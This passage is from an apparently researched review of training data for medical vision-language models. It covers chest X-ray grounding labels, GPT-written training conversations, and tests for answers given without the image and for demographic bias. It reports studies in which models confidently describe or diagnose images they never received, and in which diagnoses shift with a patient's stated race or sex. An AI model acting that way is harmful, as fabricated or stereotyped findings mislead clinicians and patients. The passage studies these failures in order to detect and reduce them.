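Fusion can also hide disagreement about whether there was an abnormality. If only one radiologist drew a box, the program leaves it unchanged. Le and colleagues multiply the training loss for each box by the number of radiologists who support it, so that boxes with more support count for more. This did better than treating every radiologist's box as equally true. RadVLM's answers contain only coordinates, so the model can't distinguish a unanimous finding from one radiologist's opinion.

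Findings marked by only one radiologist probably make up a large part of the corpus. Nguyen and colleagues count a finding as present when most of the radiologists marked it. Their counts total 9,021 training pairs of image and finding across 22 kinds of abnormality. RadVLM has 16,089 training pairs for locating a named abnormality, so about 7,000 of them, or 44%, seem to rest on one radiologist out of three. The same sum for the test images gives 2,108, exactly RadVLM's number of test pairs, which suggests that the two papers count the same thing. Dropping the pairs that rest on one radiologist would remove false alarms but also some subtle abnormalities that the others missed. Giving these pairs less weight, as Le and colleagues do, seems better.

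Even boxes that all the readers agreed on reflect the habits of very few people. Le and colleagues examined 3,516 abnormal training images and found that the same three radiologists had marked 3,315 of them (94%). The test labels suggest that other readers would have marked different things. Interstitial lung disease, a group of diseases that scar or inflame the lung tissue, was marked in 1.0% of the training images but 7.4% of the test images, while an enlarged aorta was marked in 15.7% of the training images but only 7.3% of the test images. Nguyen and colleagues drew all 18,000 images at random from the same pool, so much of this difference probably comes from the labelling.

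### RadVLM's grounding scores

Deperrois and colleagues compared RadVLM with two other chest X-ray models by mean average precision (mAP), expressed as a percentage. mAP averages precision over different levels of sensitivity and then over the kinds of target. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the reference was at least 0.5.

| Model | Body regions | Abnormalities | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
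| CheXagent | 6.2 | 26.0 | 69.7 |
| MAIRA-2 | 19.8 | 11.3 | 80.1 |
| RadVLM | 85.3 | 35.7 | 82.8 |

The score of 85.3 for body regions is weak evidence of how well the model locates disease. Every chest has a left lung in roughly the same place, and many of the regions are large, which makes an IoU of 0.5 easier to reach. The other two models had not trained on Chest ImaGenome, so they had never learned where its software draws the edges of a region. Most of the reference boxes probably come from that software, since people have checked the boxes on only about 1% of the dataset's images.

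Abnormalities vary much more in position and size than anatomical structures do, and RadVLM's score for them is less than half as high. The test is also easier than clinical use, because the model is asked to locate a named abnormality that is known to be in the image. Deperrois and colleagues also trained RadVLM to find all abnormalities without being told what to look for, but they did not test this ability because they had no comparable models. The scores therefore don't show how often RadVLM would draw a box on a healthy patient's image.

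In the phrase test, the request often helps the model by indicating where to look. "Mild left basal atelectasis" places the finding at the bottom of the left lung, whereas "atelectasis" alone gives no location. The test set also has only 189 examples. Training on all tasks together raised both the abnormality and the phrase scores.

Other researchers have published different scores for RadVLM on VinDr-CXR. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Abnormality Grounding for Vision Language Models with Knowledge Descriptions*, measured 21.9 at the same pass mark and 5.1 when they raised it to 0.75. Ranjit and colleagues give 49.5, possibly for a later version trained with reinforcement learning. Scores for this task from different papers shouldn't go into one ranking.

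Li and colleagues also used VinDr-CXR alone to train a model about one thirtieth the size of RadVLM. Their comparison shows that the skill transfers poorly between hospitals.

| Test images | MAIRA-2 | RadVLM | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Hanoi) | 4.9 | 21.9 | 25.5 |
| PadChest-GR (Alicante), six findings also in VinDr-CXR | 19.2 | 10.8 | 11.1 |

MAIRA-2, which was trained on images from Alicante but not Hanoi, did best in Alicante and worst in Hanoi. The small model's score fell by more than half on the images from Alicante. It scored 3.1 on 18 findings that had no boxes in its training data. Some of the drop may come from radiologists in the two places drawing boxes differently, but we can't tell this apart from a failure to find the abnormality using these scores.

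Li and colleagues added to the request a short description of what each abnormality looks like, for example a whitish patch in the lung for "lung opacity". This raised the small model's score in Hanoi from 13.3 to 25.5.

Another improvement came from changing the loss. Next-token training treats a wrong coordinate like any other wrong word. If the stored number is 0.57, an answer of 0.58 counts as no better than 0.97, which is on the other side of the chest. Ranjit and colleagues therefore attached a small network that predicts boxes directly and trained it with a loss that depends on distance and overlap. They then read the boxes from the model's text instead of this network, and the score on MS-CXR phrases rose from 42.4 to 76.2. The score for abnormalities in VinDr-CXR rose much less, from 27.9 to 32.3.

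### Few boxes come from experts

CARE-X has one of the largest collections of grounding examples, and most of them locate healthy anatomy.

| Task | Source | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Body regions | Chest ImaGenome | 166,496 |
| Phrases | MS-CXR | 815 |
| Phrases | PadChest-GR | 4,335 |
| Abnormalities | VinDr-CXR | 16,089 |
| Abnormalities | PadChest-GR | 4,499 |
| Abnormalities | MS-CXR | 800 |

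The corpus has 204 body-region examples for every MS-CXR phrase. About 0.5% of its roughly 5 million pairs (26,538) have boxes from experts, and some of these use the same images twice. Older datasets add little. Only 882 of 108,948 NIH images have boxes around abnormalities, according to *Anatomy-Driven Pathology Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023).

### Starting from the location

In *MedGround*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) get more examples by starting from masks (pixel-by-pixel outlines) that experts had already drawn and having a model write only the request that goes with each one. They argue that asking a model to locate on the image what each phrase in an existing report describes would copy the model's mistakes, since current models write much better than they locate.

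1. A program draws the tightest box around each outlined area and calculates its size, shape and position.
2. A vision-language model receives the image, the boxes and these measurements. It picks one or more boxes and writes a request that describes them.
3. A program rejects badly formatted output and descriptions that contradict the measurements, such as "large" for a small area.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the image with the chosen box and rejects the request if the description doesn't fit or could also refer to something else.

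About 80% of the generated examples passed, leaving 25,420 for training and 10,060 for testing. Nearly all the rejections came from the last step. Three trained annotators then reviewed the test set and accepted 78% of it by majority vote. The acceptance rate ranged from 95% for skin lesions to 43% for bacteria, where a description often fitted several similar cells. The models in the experiments were trained on examples that no person had filtered, so roughly a fifth of those examples were probably faulty too.

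None of the eight source datasets contains chest X-rays. Ultrasound images for monitoring labour supply 60% of the training examples, and the rest are microscope images, skin photographs and lung CT scans. Training on these examples raised the share of targets that MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, located correctly on the matching test sets from 17.1% to 72.8% for ultrasound and from 3.5% to 33.1% for lung CT. For bacteria, the share fell from 0.6% to zero.

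To test whether the detailed requests mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with plain category names instead. They asked for two different targets in the same image and counted a success only if the model located both. On lung CT, MedGemma-4B succeeded in 4.4% of cases after training with category names and 13.1% after training with descriptions. The models also improved on QaTa-COV19, a chest X-ray dataset they had not trained on.

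Builders who apply the method to chest X-rays need to check that the checking model handles left and right correctly. It sometimes rejected correct examples because it did not account for the patient's right side appearing on the left of the image. Stating this in the prompt raised the pass rate for such examples from 89.0% to 97.2%.

### Which findings and patients have boxes

The number of boxes for a finding depends on whether annotators chose to mark it and how often it occurred, and poorly reflects how much the finding matters in an emergency. By majority vote, VinDr-CXR's 15,000 training images include 2,348 with an enlarged aorta but only 58 with pneumothorax, 41 with a rib fracture and one with edema. Pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung tumours have no boxes of their own in this dataset because the radiologists recorded them as diagnoses for the whole image. MS-CXR has boxes for pneumonia,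 pneumothorax and edema, but few examples of any finding.

Nearly all the expert boxes in these corpora come from hospitals in Boston, Hanoi and Alicante. Stanford supplies a third of RadVLM's examples but no boxes. VinDr-CXR, the largest set of abnormality boxes, contains only posteroanterior images, so it has no bedside X-rays.

The datasets record different demographic information about patients. Chest ImaGenome gives sex and a ten-year age band for each image. VinDr-CXR and PadChest don't record race, so a researcher comparing disease grounding across racial groups would have to link MS-CXR to the Boston patient records. If MS-CXR's patients resemble those in MIMIC-CXR, about 30 of RadVLM's 189 test phrases come from Black patients and about six from Asian patients. A score of 80% on 30 phrases has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, so the test could miss a substantial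 gap in performance between racial groups.

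## Generating questions and conversations with commercial models

Reports, labels and bounding boxes supply answers, but doctors ask many questions that no source dataset contains, and they often ask follow-ups. Dataset builders usually have a commercial language model write these exchanges in four steps.

1. A program collects the text that belongs to an image: the caption or report, and any labels and boxes.
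2. It sends this text, without the image, to the language model and asks for a conversation in which an assistant answers as if it could see the image.
3. The language model writes the questions and answers.
4. The program stores them with the image and leaves out the text they came from.

The finished record doesn't show which statements came from the report and which the language model added.

### LLaVA-Med

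Li and colleagues brought this method to medicine in 2023. Most of their corpus needed no generated text, because the answers were the original captions of 600,000 figures from journal articles. Each request was to describe the figure, concisely if the caption had fewer than 30 words and in detail otherwise.

GPT-4 then wrote conversations for 60,000 figures of five types: chest X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans, microscope images of tissue, and photographs of organs and specimens. Some captions are too short to support a conversation, so in one version of the corpus GPT-4 also received the sentences in the article that mention the figure.

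The prompt told GPT-4 that it had no access to the image, but to describe everything as being "in the image", to avoid words like "caption", and to leave out dates, numbers and other specifics that might reveal the source. These rules make the conversations sound natural, but they remove clues that would help a checker spot an answer the image can't support. One sample conversation in the prompt broke the rules by mentioning the patient's 14th day in hospital, a detail that came from the article.

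### One conversation taken apart

Li and colleagues published a conversation about a chest CT scan of a large lung lesion with a hollow centre. GPT-4 generated the conversation from the scan's caption and two sentences from the source article.

| Statement in the answers | Source | What the image might not show |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion is at the back of the right upper lobe | Article | Probably visible, if the printed slice passes through the lesion |
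| It is probably growing into the chest wall | Caption | The growth, if it is in a different slice |
| Dying tissue can leave a cavity, and infections, autoimmune diseases and cancer can all cause one | General knowledge | Any of this, since it applies to all such lesions |
| The lesion suggests cancer | Caption, which calls it malignant | Whether it is cancer, because some infections look similar |
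| A biopsy would be needed to confirm the type of cancer | General knowledge | Whether the patient has already had one |

The statement about cancer is the most troublesome because GPT-4 already had the diagnosis when it wrote what looks like an interpretation of the scan. A model trained on many such answers may learn to suggest cancer more confidently than an image alone justifies.

The conversation also omits the caption's statement that the doctors suspected enlarged lymph nodes near the root of the right lung.

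### Did more conversations help?

Li and colleagues tested their method with an ablation, which trains several versions of a model with one part changed. The first column of scores below comes from GPT-4's comparison of each model's answers with GPT-4's own. The other columns show average scores on three existing sets of questions about medical images, before and after three rounds of further training on questions from those sets.

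| Generated conversations used in training | Score from GPT-4 | Existing questions | Existing questions, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39.9 | 39.1 | 56.2 |
| 60,000 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 58.6 |
| 60,000, with article sentences | 50.2 | 41.2 | 65.3 |

The score rose from 39.9 to 49.4, but 143 of the 193 test questions came from the same process that generated the training conversations. GPT-4 also wrote its own answers from the captions. The increase therefore partly reflects the model learning to imitate the way GPT-4 retells a caption. On the existing questions, six times as many training conversations added only 1.6 points.

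The benefit of the article sentences is also uncertain. They seem to add almost seven points in the last column, but the order reversed after one round of further training instead of three: 54.8 for 10,000 conversations, 50.6 for 60,000 and 46.7 with article sentences. For chest X-rays, adding the sentences slightly lowered the score GPT-4 gave, from 57.3 to 56.2. These results are now mainly of historical interest because builders have moved on to newer generators and base models.

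### RadVLM

Deperrois and colleagues applied the same method to hospital reports. Their prompt contains the radiology report, the list of abnormalities, the projection and the patient's gender. For grounded conversations, it also contains phrases from the report with their bounding boxes. The language model has to write five to ten rounds of questions and answers.

The corpus has 80,312 ordinary conversations and 3,083 grounded ones, and training repeats the grounded ones four times. The language model copies the coordinates from boxes that experts drew, so it doesn't have to estimate locations.

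A model that works from the report without the image has to guess what is visible. The prompt asks for details that "can be reasonably inferred from the X-ray image alone", but the model can judge this only from the report's wording. In one published test example, the expected answer describes a chest X-ray "of a female patient", but the word "female" came from the hospital's records. Including the patient's gender in the prompt also makes stereotyped answers possible.

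Even simple rewording can introduce errors. In another published conversation, the first answer rules out "collapsed lung areas", and the next mentions possible atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The language model was probably rewording a report that ruled out a pneumothorax, and its everyday phrase also covers atelectasis.

The paper lists GPT-4o-mini as the model used to generate the training conversations, but the dataset page by Deperrois and colleagues lists GPT-4o. The two sources disagree in the same way about the edited reports. The builders used the larger GPT-4o for the 680 test conversations because they wanted higher quality. The release has 86,155 ordinary conversations, almost 6,000 more than the paper reports, so the builders may have generated the conversations again, but neither document confirms this. Experts have not checked the conversations or the edits by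 hand.

### Templates and open models

The simplest alternative is a fixed template, a prepared sentence into which a program inserts a label, as in RadVLM's classification pairs. The answer repeats any mistake in the label, but there is no language model involved to add new ones. Templates also cost almost nothing and give the same result every time. However, they lack variety, and Deperrois and colleagues argue that models trained on predefined responses adapt poorly to the questions doctors ask.

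RaDialog combines the two approaches. For each task, Pellegrini and colleagues wrote ten versions of the request by hand. Existing datasets supply the answers for tasks such as listing findings and naming the projection. Vicuna-13B, an open model, generates the other answers, including summaries, explanations in simple language and responses about a particular body region.

Their report-correction task starts with a deliberately unreliable report:

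1. An image classifier predicts the findings, and Vicuna writes a report from that list alone.
2. A report labeller extracts the findings from Vicuna's report.
3. A program compares them with the reference labels and puts the differences into a complaint, such as "I think the patient has" one finding "but does not have" another.
4. Vicuna rewrites the report accordingly.

The builder knows which findings the new report should add or remove, so a program could check whether Vicuna made those changes, but it couldn't check an open-ended conversation the same way.

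Most other RaDialog conversations begin with the radiologist's own report, so the model can often answer the next question from the text. In a later version, Pellegrini and colleagues randomly shortened or removed the report in three tasks to make the model rely more on the image.

*CliQ-RRG* uses a fine-tuned open model to turn a draft report into questions that can be answered only with yes or no, followed by a short summary. This makes each answer easy to check but loses hedges such as "possible".

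### Generators that see the image

Another option is to give the generator the image as well as the text. *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale* (2024) did this for PubMedVision, a corpus made from journal figures. Three medical experts compared four descriptions of each of 90 images: the original caption, a version rewritten by a text-only model, a description distilled from the image-reading model GPT-4V, and a version rewritten by a model given both the image and the text. The experts rated the last kind best overall. It also produced the best results when the researchers trained the same model on 60,000 examples of each kind.

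A generator that sees the image can leave out details that aren't visible, but it can also misread the image, so some builders add a second model to check the first. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one model to write multiple-choice questions about journal figures and another, the verifier, to grade them. Both models received the figure, its caption and any passages in the article that refer to it.

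The verifier first applied seven pass-or-fail tests. For example, the question had to make sense without the caption, have exactly one correct option, be medically valid and agree with the image. Questions that passed then received a score:

$$S = \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{penalties}}{\text{points available}}$$

The verifier awarded points for qualities such as plausible wrong options and concise wording, and deducted points for faults such as medical errors. Huang and colleagues kept questions that scored at least 0.967. For example, a question that loses two of 17 available points for wordiness scores 15/17, or 0.88, and is rejected.

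| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Figures with captions | | 23,788 |
| Verifier was able to grade the question | 153 | 23,635 |
| Passed all seven tests | 732 | 22,903 |
| Reached the required score | 9,816 | 13,087 |

The filter removed 45% of the material. More than nine tenths of these removals happened at the last stage, where a flaw in style was enough for rejection, so the 45% does not measure how often the generator made medical mistakes.

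To measure the benefit, Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL on 5,000 questions of each kind. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of medical image questions.

| Training questions | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.14 | 53.50 |
| Written from text only | 54.25 | 54.41 |
| Written from text and image | 54.80 | 55.15 |
| Written from text and image, with detailed quality rules | 54.72 | 57.33 |
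| The same, filtered by the verifier | 55.85 | 57.56 |

Giving the generator the image added less than one point for either model. The verifier added 1.13 points for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one. Some of these gains could be due to chance, because scores on individual question sets changed much more. On one, the smaller model's score fell 2.7 points when the generator received the detailed rules, then rose 4.3 when the verifier filtered the questions.

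These gains also depended on reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for choosing the correct option. When Huang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered questions, with generated reasoning added, the smaller model stayed at 49.1 and the larger one fell to 51.9. RadVLM and LLaVA-Med both use ordinary fine-tuning, so filtering may not help them in the same way.

### How often is generated text wrong?

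No published audit of generated conversations about medical images seems large enough to be useful. The available checks are either small or cover other kinds of generated text.

Five imaging specialists checked a sample of Huang and colleagues' questions. They found 14 of 15 accepted questions usable and rejected one because the image had too little contrast. With so few questions, the true share of accepted questions that are usable could be from 68% to almost 100%. Three of the usable questions scored only two out of four for medical correctness.

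Huang and colleagues also had 20 rejected questions reviewed, only seven of them by specialists and the rest by the researchers themselves. The reviewers agreed with the verifier's reason for rejection in 17 cases. In the other three, the verifier had marked the patient's age, sex or medical history as unsupported, although the caption or article mentioned it.

The most informative error counts come from instruction pairs about sound recordings. In *StethoLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models such as GPT-4o to write 77,027 instruction pairs about heart and lung sounds from the labels alone. This method closely resembles text-only generation for images. A clinically trained member of the team checked ten pairs from each of seven tasks.

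| Result | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | | 56 (80%) |
| Unsupported explanation | Crackles in a patient with pneumonia become evidence of "fluid accumulation and alveolar collapse" | 11 (16%) |
| Invented sound | The label lists only wheezing, but the answer adds rhonchi (low-pitched, snore-like sounds) | 2 (3%) |
| Contradiction | The answer contradicts the labels | 1 (1%) |

Answers went beyond the labels more often when questions invited more explanation. Nine of ten answers were accurate when the task was to detect a sound, but only six of ten when it was to list possible diagnoses. Overall accuracy was 80%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The reviewer compared the answers with the labels, not the recordings, so this check couldn't reveal wrong labels.

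Language models also make mistakes on narrower writing tasks. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite radiology reports to include either a specified error or a harmless change. A clinician reviewed 400 of the 4,000 results and flagged 28 (7%). In some, the model had made no meaningful change, and in others the stated severity of the error was wrong.

Errors add up over a conversation. Suppose that each answer has a 3% chance of containing an invented finding, as in the heart and lung audit, and that a conversation has seven answers. If the errors are independent, the share of conversations with at least one is

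$$1 - 0.97^7 \approx 0.19$$

In a corpus the size of RadVLM's, that would be about 15,000 ordinary conversations. The real number could be much higher or lower, so an audit is worthwhile. Auditing a few hundred conversations would give a rough estimate. One reviewer could mark each statement as supported by the report, supported by general medical knowledge, or unsupported, while a radiologist checks whether the image shows it. They should also record important findings that the conversation leaves out.

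### Cost, coverage and repeatability

The main reason to use a commercial model is that writing conversations by hand takes so long. If a radiologist took ten minutes to write each one, RadVLM's 80,312 ordinary conversations would take about 13,400 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Reports and labels also contain no such exchanges to copy, whereas a language model can phrase the same fact in many ways, define medical terms and connect a question to an earlier answer.

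Other researchers may be unable to repeat work that relies on a commercial model, because the company can change or withdraw the model, and a name like GPT-4o can cover several versions. If that happens, the existing conversations remain usable, but nobody can generate more from the same source. This already matters for RadVLM, whose public release leaves out the 2,225 conversations based on PadChest-GR. Deperrois and colleagues suggest that users recreate the missing parts by following the original procedure, but a different model would produce different conversations and possibly different errors.

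Withdrawing a model also prevents some useful experiments. To find out how the patient's gender affects the conversations, a researcher would remove gender from the prompt, regenerate the conversations and compare the two sets. If the original model is gone, that comparison will mix the effect of removing gender with the effect of changing models. Running both prompts on a new model would avoid this, but would show only how that model behaves.

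Open models are now a realistic alternative. Huang and colleagues used only models that anyone can download and keep, and published their prompts. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers, without sending reports to a company. To make the generated text repeatable, the corpus builder still has to save the exact model version, prompt, settings and random seed, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

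## Checking generated text for blind answers and stereotypes

A reviewer who reads generated conversations one at a time can catch an invented finding, but will probably miss a question that gives away its own answer, which a model can learn to answer without using the image. The reviewer will probably also miss cases where the language model that wrote the text treated patients differently because of their sex or race. These faults show up only when someone compares many question-answer pairs, or several versions of the same pair.

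### How a question gives away its answer

A language model that writes questions from a report already has the answers in its input. In a conversation published by Deperrois and colleagues, the user asks whether the X-ray shows signs of past surgery, and the answer is yes, because there are surgical clips in the abdomen. The model probably generated this question because the report mentioned the clips. If it seldom generates questions about surgery when the report doesn't mention any, "yes" is a good guess for any question about surgery, even without the image.

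Questions that can be answered or guessed without the image existed before commercial generators. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) gives examples from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two older question sets written by clinicians. "Which organ is part of the urinary system?" needs no image, and "pneumonia" is often a correct guess when a question asks about disease in a lung. Training rewards a model for using clues in the wording just as it does for using the image.

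### A corpus in which 80% of the answers are "yes"

Suppose a corpus pairs 1,000 images with the question "Is there fluid around the lungs?", and the answer is "yes" for 800 of them. One model always answers "yes". Another uses the image, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, but answers "yes" when it has no image.

| | Always answers yes | Uses the image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the image | 800 (80%) | 880 (88%) |
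| Correct without the image | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Correct answers that change after a swap for an image with the same finding | 0 | 104 of 880 (12%) |
| Correct answers that change after a swap for an image with the opposite finding | 0 | 720 of 880 (82%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |

Removing the image lowers the second model's score by only 8 percentage points, although the model used the image for every answer. The swaps distinguish the two models much better. In the last swap, the researcher replaces an X-ray that shows fluid with another patient's X-ray that doesn't, or the reverse. A model that uses the image should then change its answer. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, also reveals the problem with the first model, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

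### Swapping real chest X-rays

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues ran these tests on eight open systems using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR images (*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, 2026). The table shows results for six of them, all in percent. Balanced accuracy covers only questions that need the image, and the swap columns cover only questions about whether a finding is present.

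| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy | Correct answers changed, same finding | Correct answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text, which receives no image | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
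| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

LLaVA-Med answered yes every time. When the X-ray was replaced, Mistral changed its answers about as often if the finding stayed the same as if it was reversed, so it was reacting to the image but not to the disease. Even the three models that used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

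Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. For 452 of the questions, the finding was present, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100% on them. The text-only model scored 91.8% on these questions, about 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B, which had the images. On a separate balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

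The result for LLaVA-Med is striking because GPT-4 wrote the model's training conversations without seeing the images. But Lotfinia and colleagues did not retrain the model on other data, so we can't tell whether those conversations caused the result.

The results of tests that remove the image also depend on how a model responds without a relevant image. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, the three image-using models answered "no" whenever they answered. Their accuracy then reflected how many of the correct answers were "no". Replacing each X-ray with another real X-ray avoids this problem.

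Covering part of the image is a finer test. A black box over the area a radiologist had marked changed 18% to 34% of the three models' correct answers, while a box of the same size in a corner changed 3% to 10%. For atelectasis, covering the marked area changed none of the correct answers from Qwen or MedGemma, so those two models were probably relying on another part of the image or on the question.

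### Mirage: high scores without any image

Commercial models also answer questions about images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 such questions to models including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that wasn't there, GPT-5 wrote a complete normal report.

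The researchers then ran four models on six existing question sets, three of them medical, with and without the images. They defined a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical sets were among the easiest to answer this way. But these percentages include lucky guesses. One of the medical sets, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. On a balanced yes-or-no set, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them will get about 50% right, which gives it a mirage score of 62.5% even if the questions contain no clues.

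Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA, with the images removed. This is stronger evidence about generated text, because GPT-4o wrote ReXVQA's roughly 696,000 multiple-choice questions from radiology reports alone. On test questions it had not seen, the text-only model beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored the human readers by more than 10%. (*Mirage* calls these readers radiologists, but they were three residents, according to Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ReXVQA*.)

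The builders' own checks could not have revealed this. Pal and colleagues had experts compare 200 questions with the X-rays, and only one didn't match, but a set of accurate questions can still have predictable answers. The wrong options may be one source of clues, since GPT-4o invented them, while the right option came from the report. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a guesser given only the question and the options scored 53.75% across six medical datasets.

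Builders can use the same experiment to test a corpus before training a vision-language model on it. They train a text-only model on part of the corpus and test it on the rest, keeping all of a patient's pairs on the same side of the split. Asadi and colleagues did this on a single small machine. If the text-only model does much better than always giving the most common answer, the wording contains clues to the answers. A weak model may miss these clues. In *PathoJev* (2026), a paper on microscope images of tissue, the smaller of two models scored 62.1% on one question set without images, and the larger 86.2%.

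A builder who tests an existing model instead should not tell it that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 this and asked it to guess, it scored lower on most kinds of question.

### Repairing the pairs

The obvious repair is to delete every question that a model can answer blind. Asadi and colleagues propose this for test sets under the name B-Clean, which removes any question that at least one of the compared models gets right without the image. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. Luck accounts for much of that figure. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that at least one is right is

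$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

About half of the questions would therefore disappear even if every one of them needed the image.

Deleting the pairs that a model can answer without the image can harm a training corpus. In the invented corpus above, a model that always says yes answers all 800 "yes" pairs correctly without the image. Deleting those leaves 200 pairs, all with the answer "no", and a model trained on them would learn to answer that there is no fluid.

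It is better to balance the answers by asking each question about as many images with the finding as without it, so that the wording no longer predicts the answer. In a conversation, the generator could write questions from one patient's report and then answer them for a second patient whose findings differ. Neutral wording also helps remove clues from the question. *SurgCheck* (2026) replaced instrument names in questions about surgical images with words like "tool", and accuracy dropped substantially although the images and correct answers were unchanged.

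Some researchers change the training as well. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses pairs of similar-looking images with different labels, so that a model does worse in training if it ignores the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found signs that models sometimes answer from patterns in the text and sometimes behave internally as if an image were present. It suggests that cleaner text may fix only the first problem.

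### What models assume about a patient

When a model has no image, it may fall back on the description of the patient. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI scan or a skin mole. Each prompt referred to one attached image, but none was attached. The prompts either left the patient undescribed or gave an age (32 or 65), a sex and a race (white, Black or brown). Vohra sent each version to each model 100 times, for a total of 11,700 requests.

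The table shows the model's most common diagnosis for the missing chest X-ray and how often the model gave it. The table omits patients described as brown.

| Description | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pneumonia, 7% | No diagnosis |
| White man, 32 | Pneumothorax, 54% | No diagnosis |
| White woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 53% | No diagnosis |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 43% |
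| Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 13% |
| White man, 65 | Chronic obstructive lung disease, 41% | No diagnosis |
| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia, 43% | No diagnosis |
| Black man, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | No diagnosis |
| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | No diagnosis |

Sarcoidosis causes clumps of inflamed cells, often in the lungs. In a hiatal hernia, part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Gemini rarely gave a diagnosis for any description.

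Vohra measured how far a description shifted the answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have nothing in common:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the shares of each answer with and without the description, and $H$ is the entropy in bits, which measures how spread out the answers are. Claude's answers shifted the most. It always declined to diagnose the mole when given no description, but answered melanoma 94% of the time when the user was described as a 65-year-old white man, a divergence of 0.83. Rewording the prompts without changing the patient produced a divergence of at most 0.08. However, Claude declined every time when "skin mole" was changed to "skin lesion".

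These shifts may reflect real disease rates rather than prejudice. Melanoma is more common in older white people, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, and Vohra's design can't separate a stereotype from knowledge of such rates. Both are harmful in training text because the stored answer should describe this patient's X-ray, and a diagnosis isn't supported just because it is common among similar patients.

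Vohra also found that in 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still filled in the separate diagnosis field. A program that copied only that field into a corpus would omit the warning.

### The same radiology cases with a different race or sex

A generator normally has a report to work from, so it has less to guess than the models in *Hearsay*. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested models that had real information about each case. They wrote eight versions of each of 286 published teaching cases, describing the patient as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White and as male or female. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version from the medical history plus either the images or a written description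 of the findings. With three kinds of prompt and three repetitions, the models gave 123,552 responses. A diagnosis counted as correct if at least two of three radiologists accepted it.

| Prompt | Comparisons between groups | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96 | 10 |
| Repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results | 96 | 4 |
| Think step by step | 96 | 0 |

Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased and that step-by-step reasoning may help, but the evidence for both conclusions is weak. They counted differences with p-values below 0.05 as significant, without correcting for the number of tests. Across 288 comparisons, chance alone would produce about 14 such differences, and they found 14. The contrast between ten and zero is less convincing than it looks because the comparisons reuse the same answers, which tends to make false positives cluster.

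The differences were also small. One of the largest was in Gemini's accuracy from images with the basic prompt, which was 28.9% for Hispanic women and 25.4% for White women. GPT-5 showed no significant difference by race or sex when it worked from written findings, the condition closest to writing a conversation from a report.

Older models may have been worse. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), cited by Horiuchi and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 reproduced racial and gender stereotypes and that its lists of possible diagnoses changed with how the patient was described. This result matters mainly for corpora that GPT-4 helped to write, such as LLaVA-Med's.

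### From the generator to the trained model

Vohra and Horiuchi and colleagues tested models on diagnosis. Writing training conversations is a different task, and a model may not introduce a stereotype if the report already states the findings. The risk is probably greater when a question calls for an explanation, a likely cause or advice, because the report often provides none of these.

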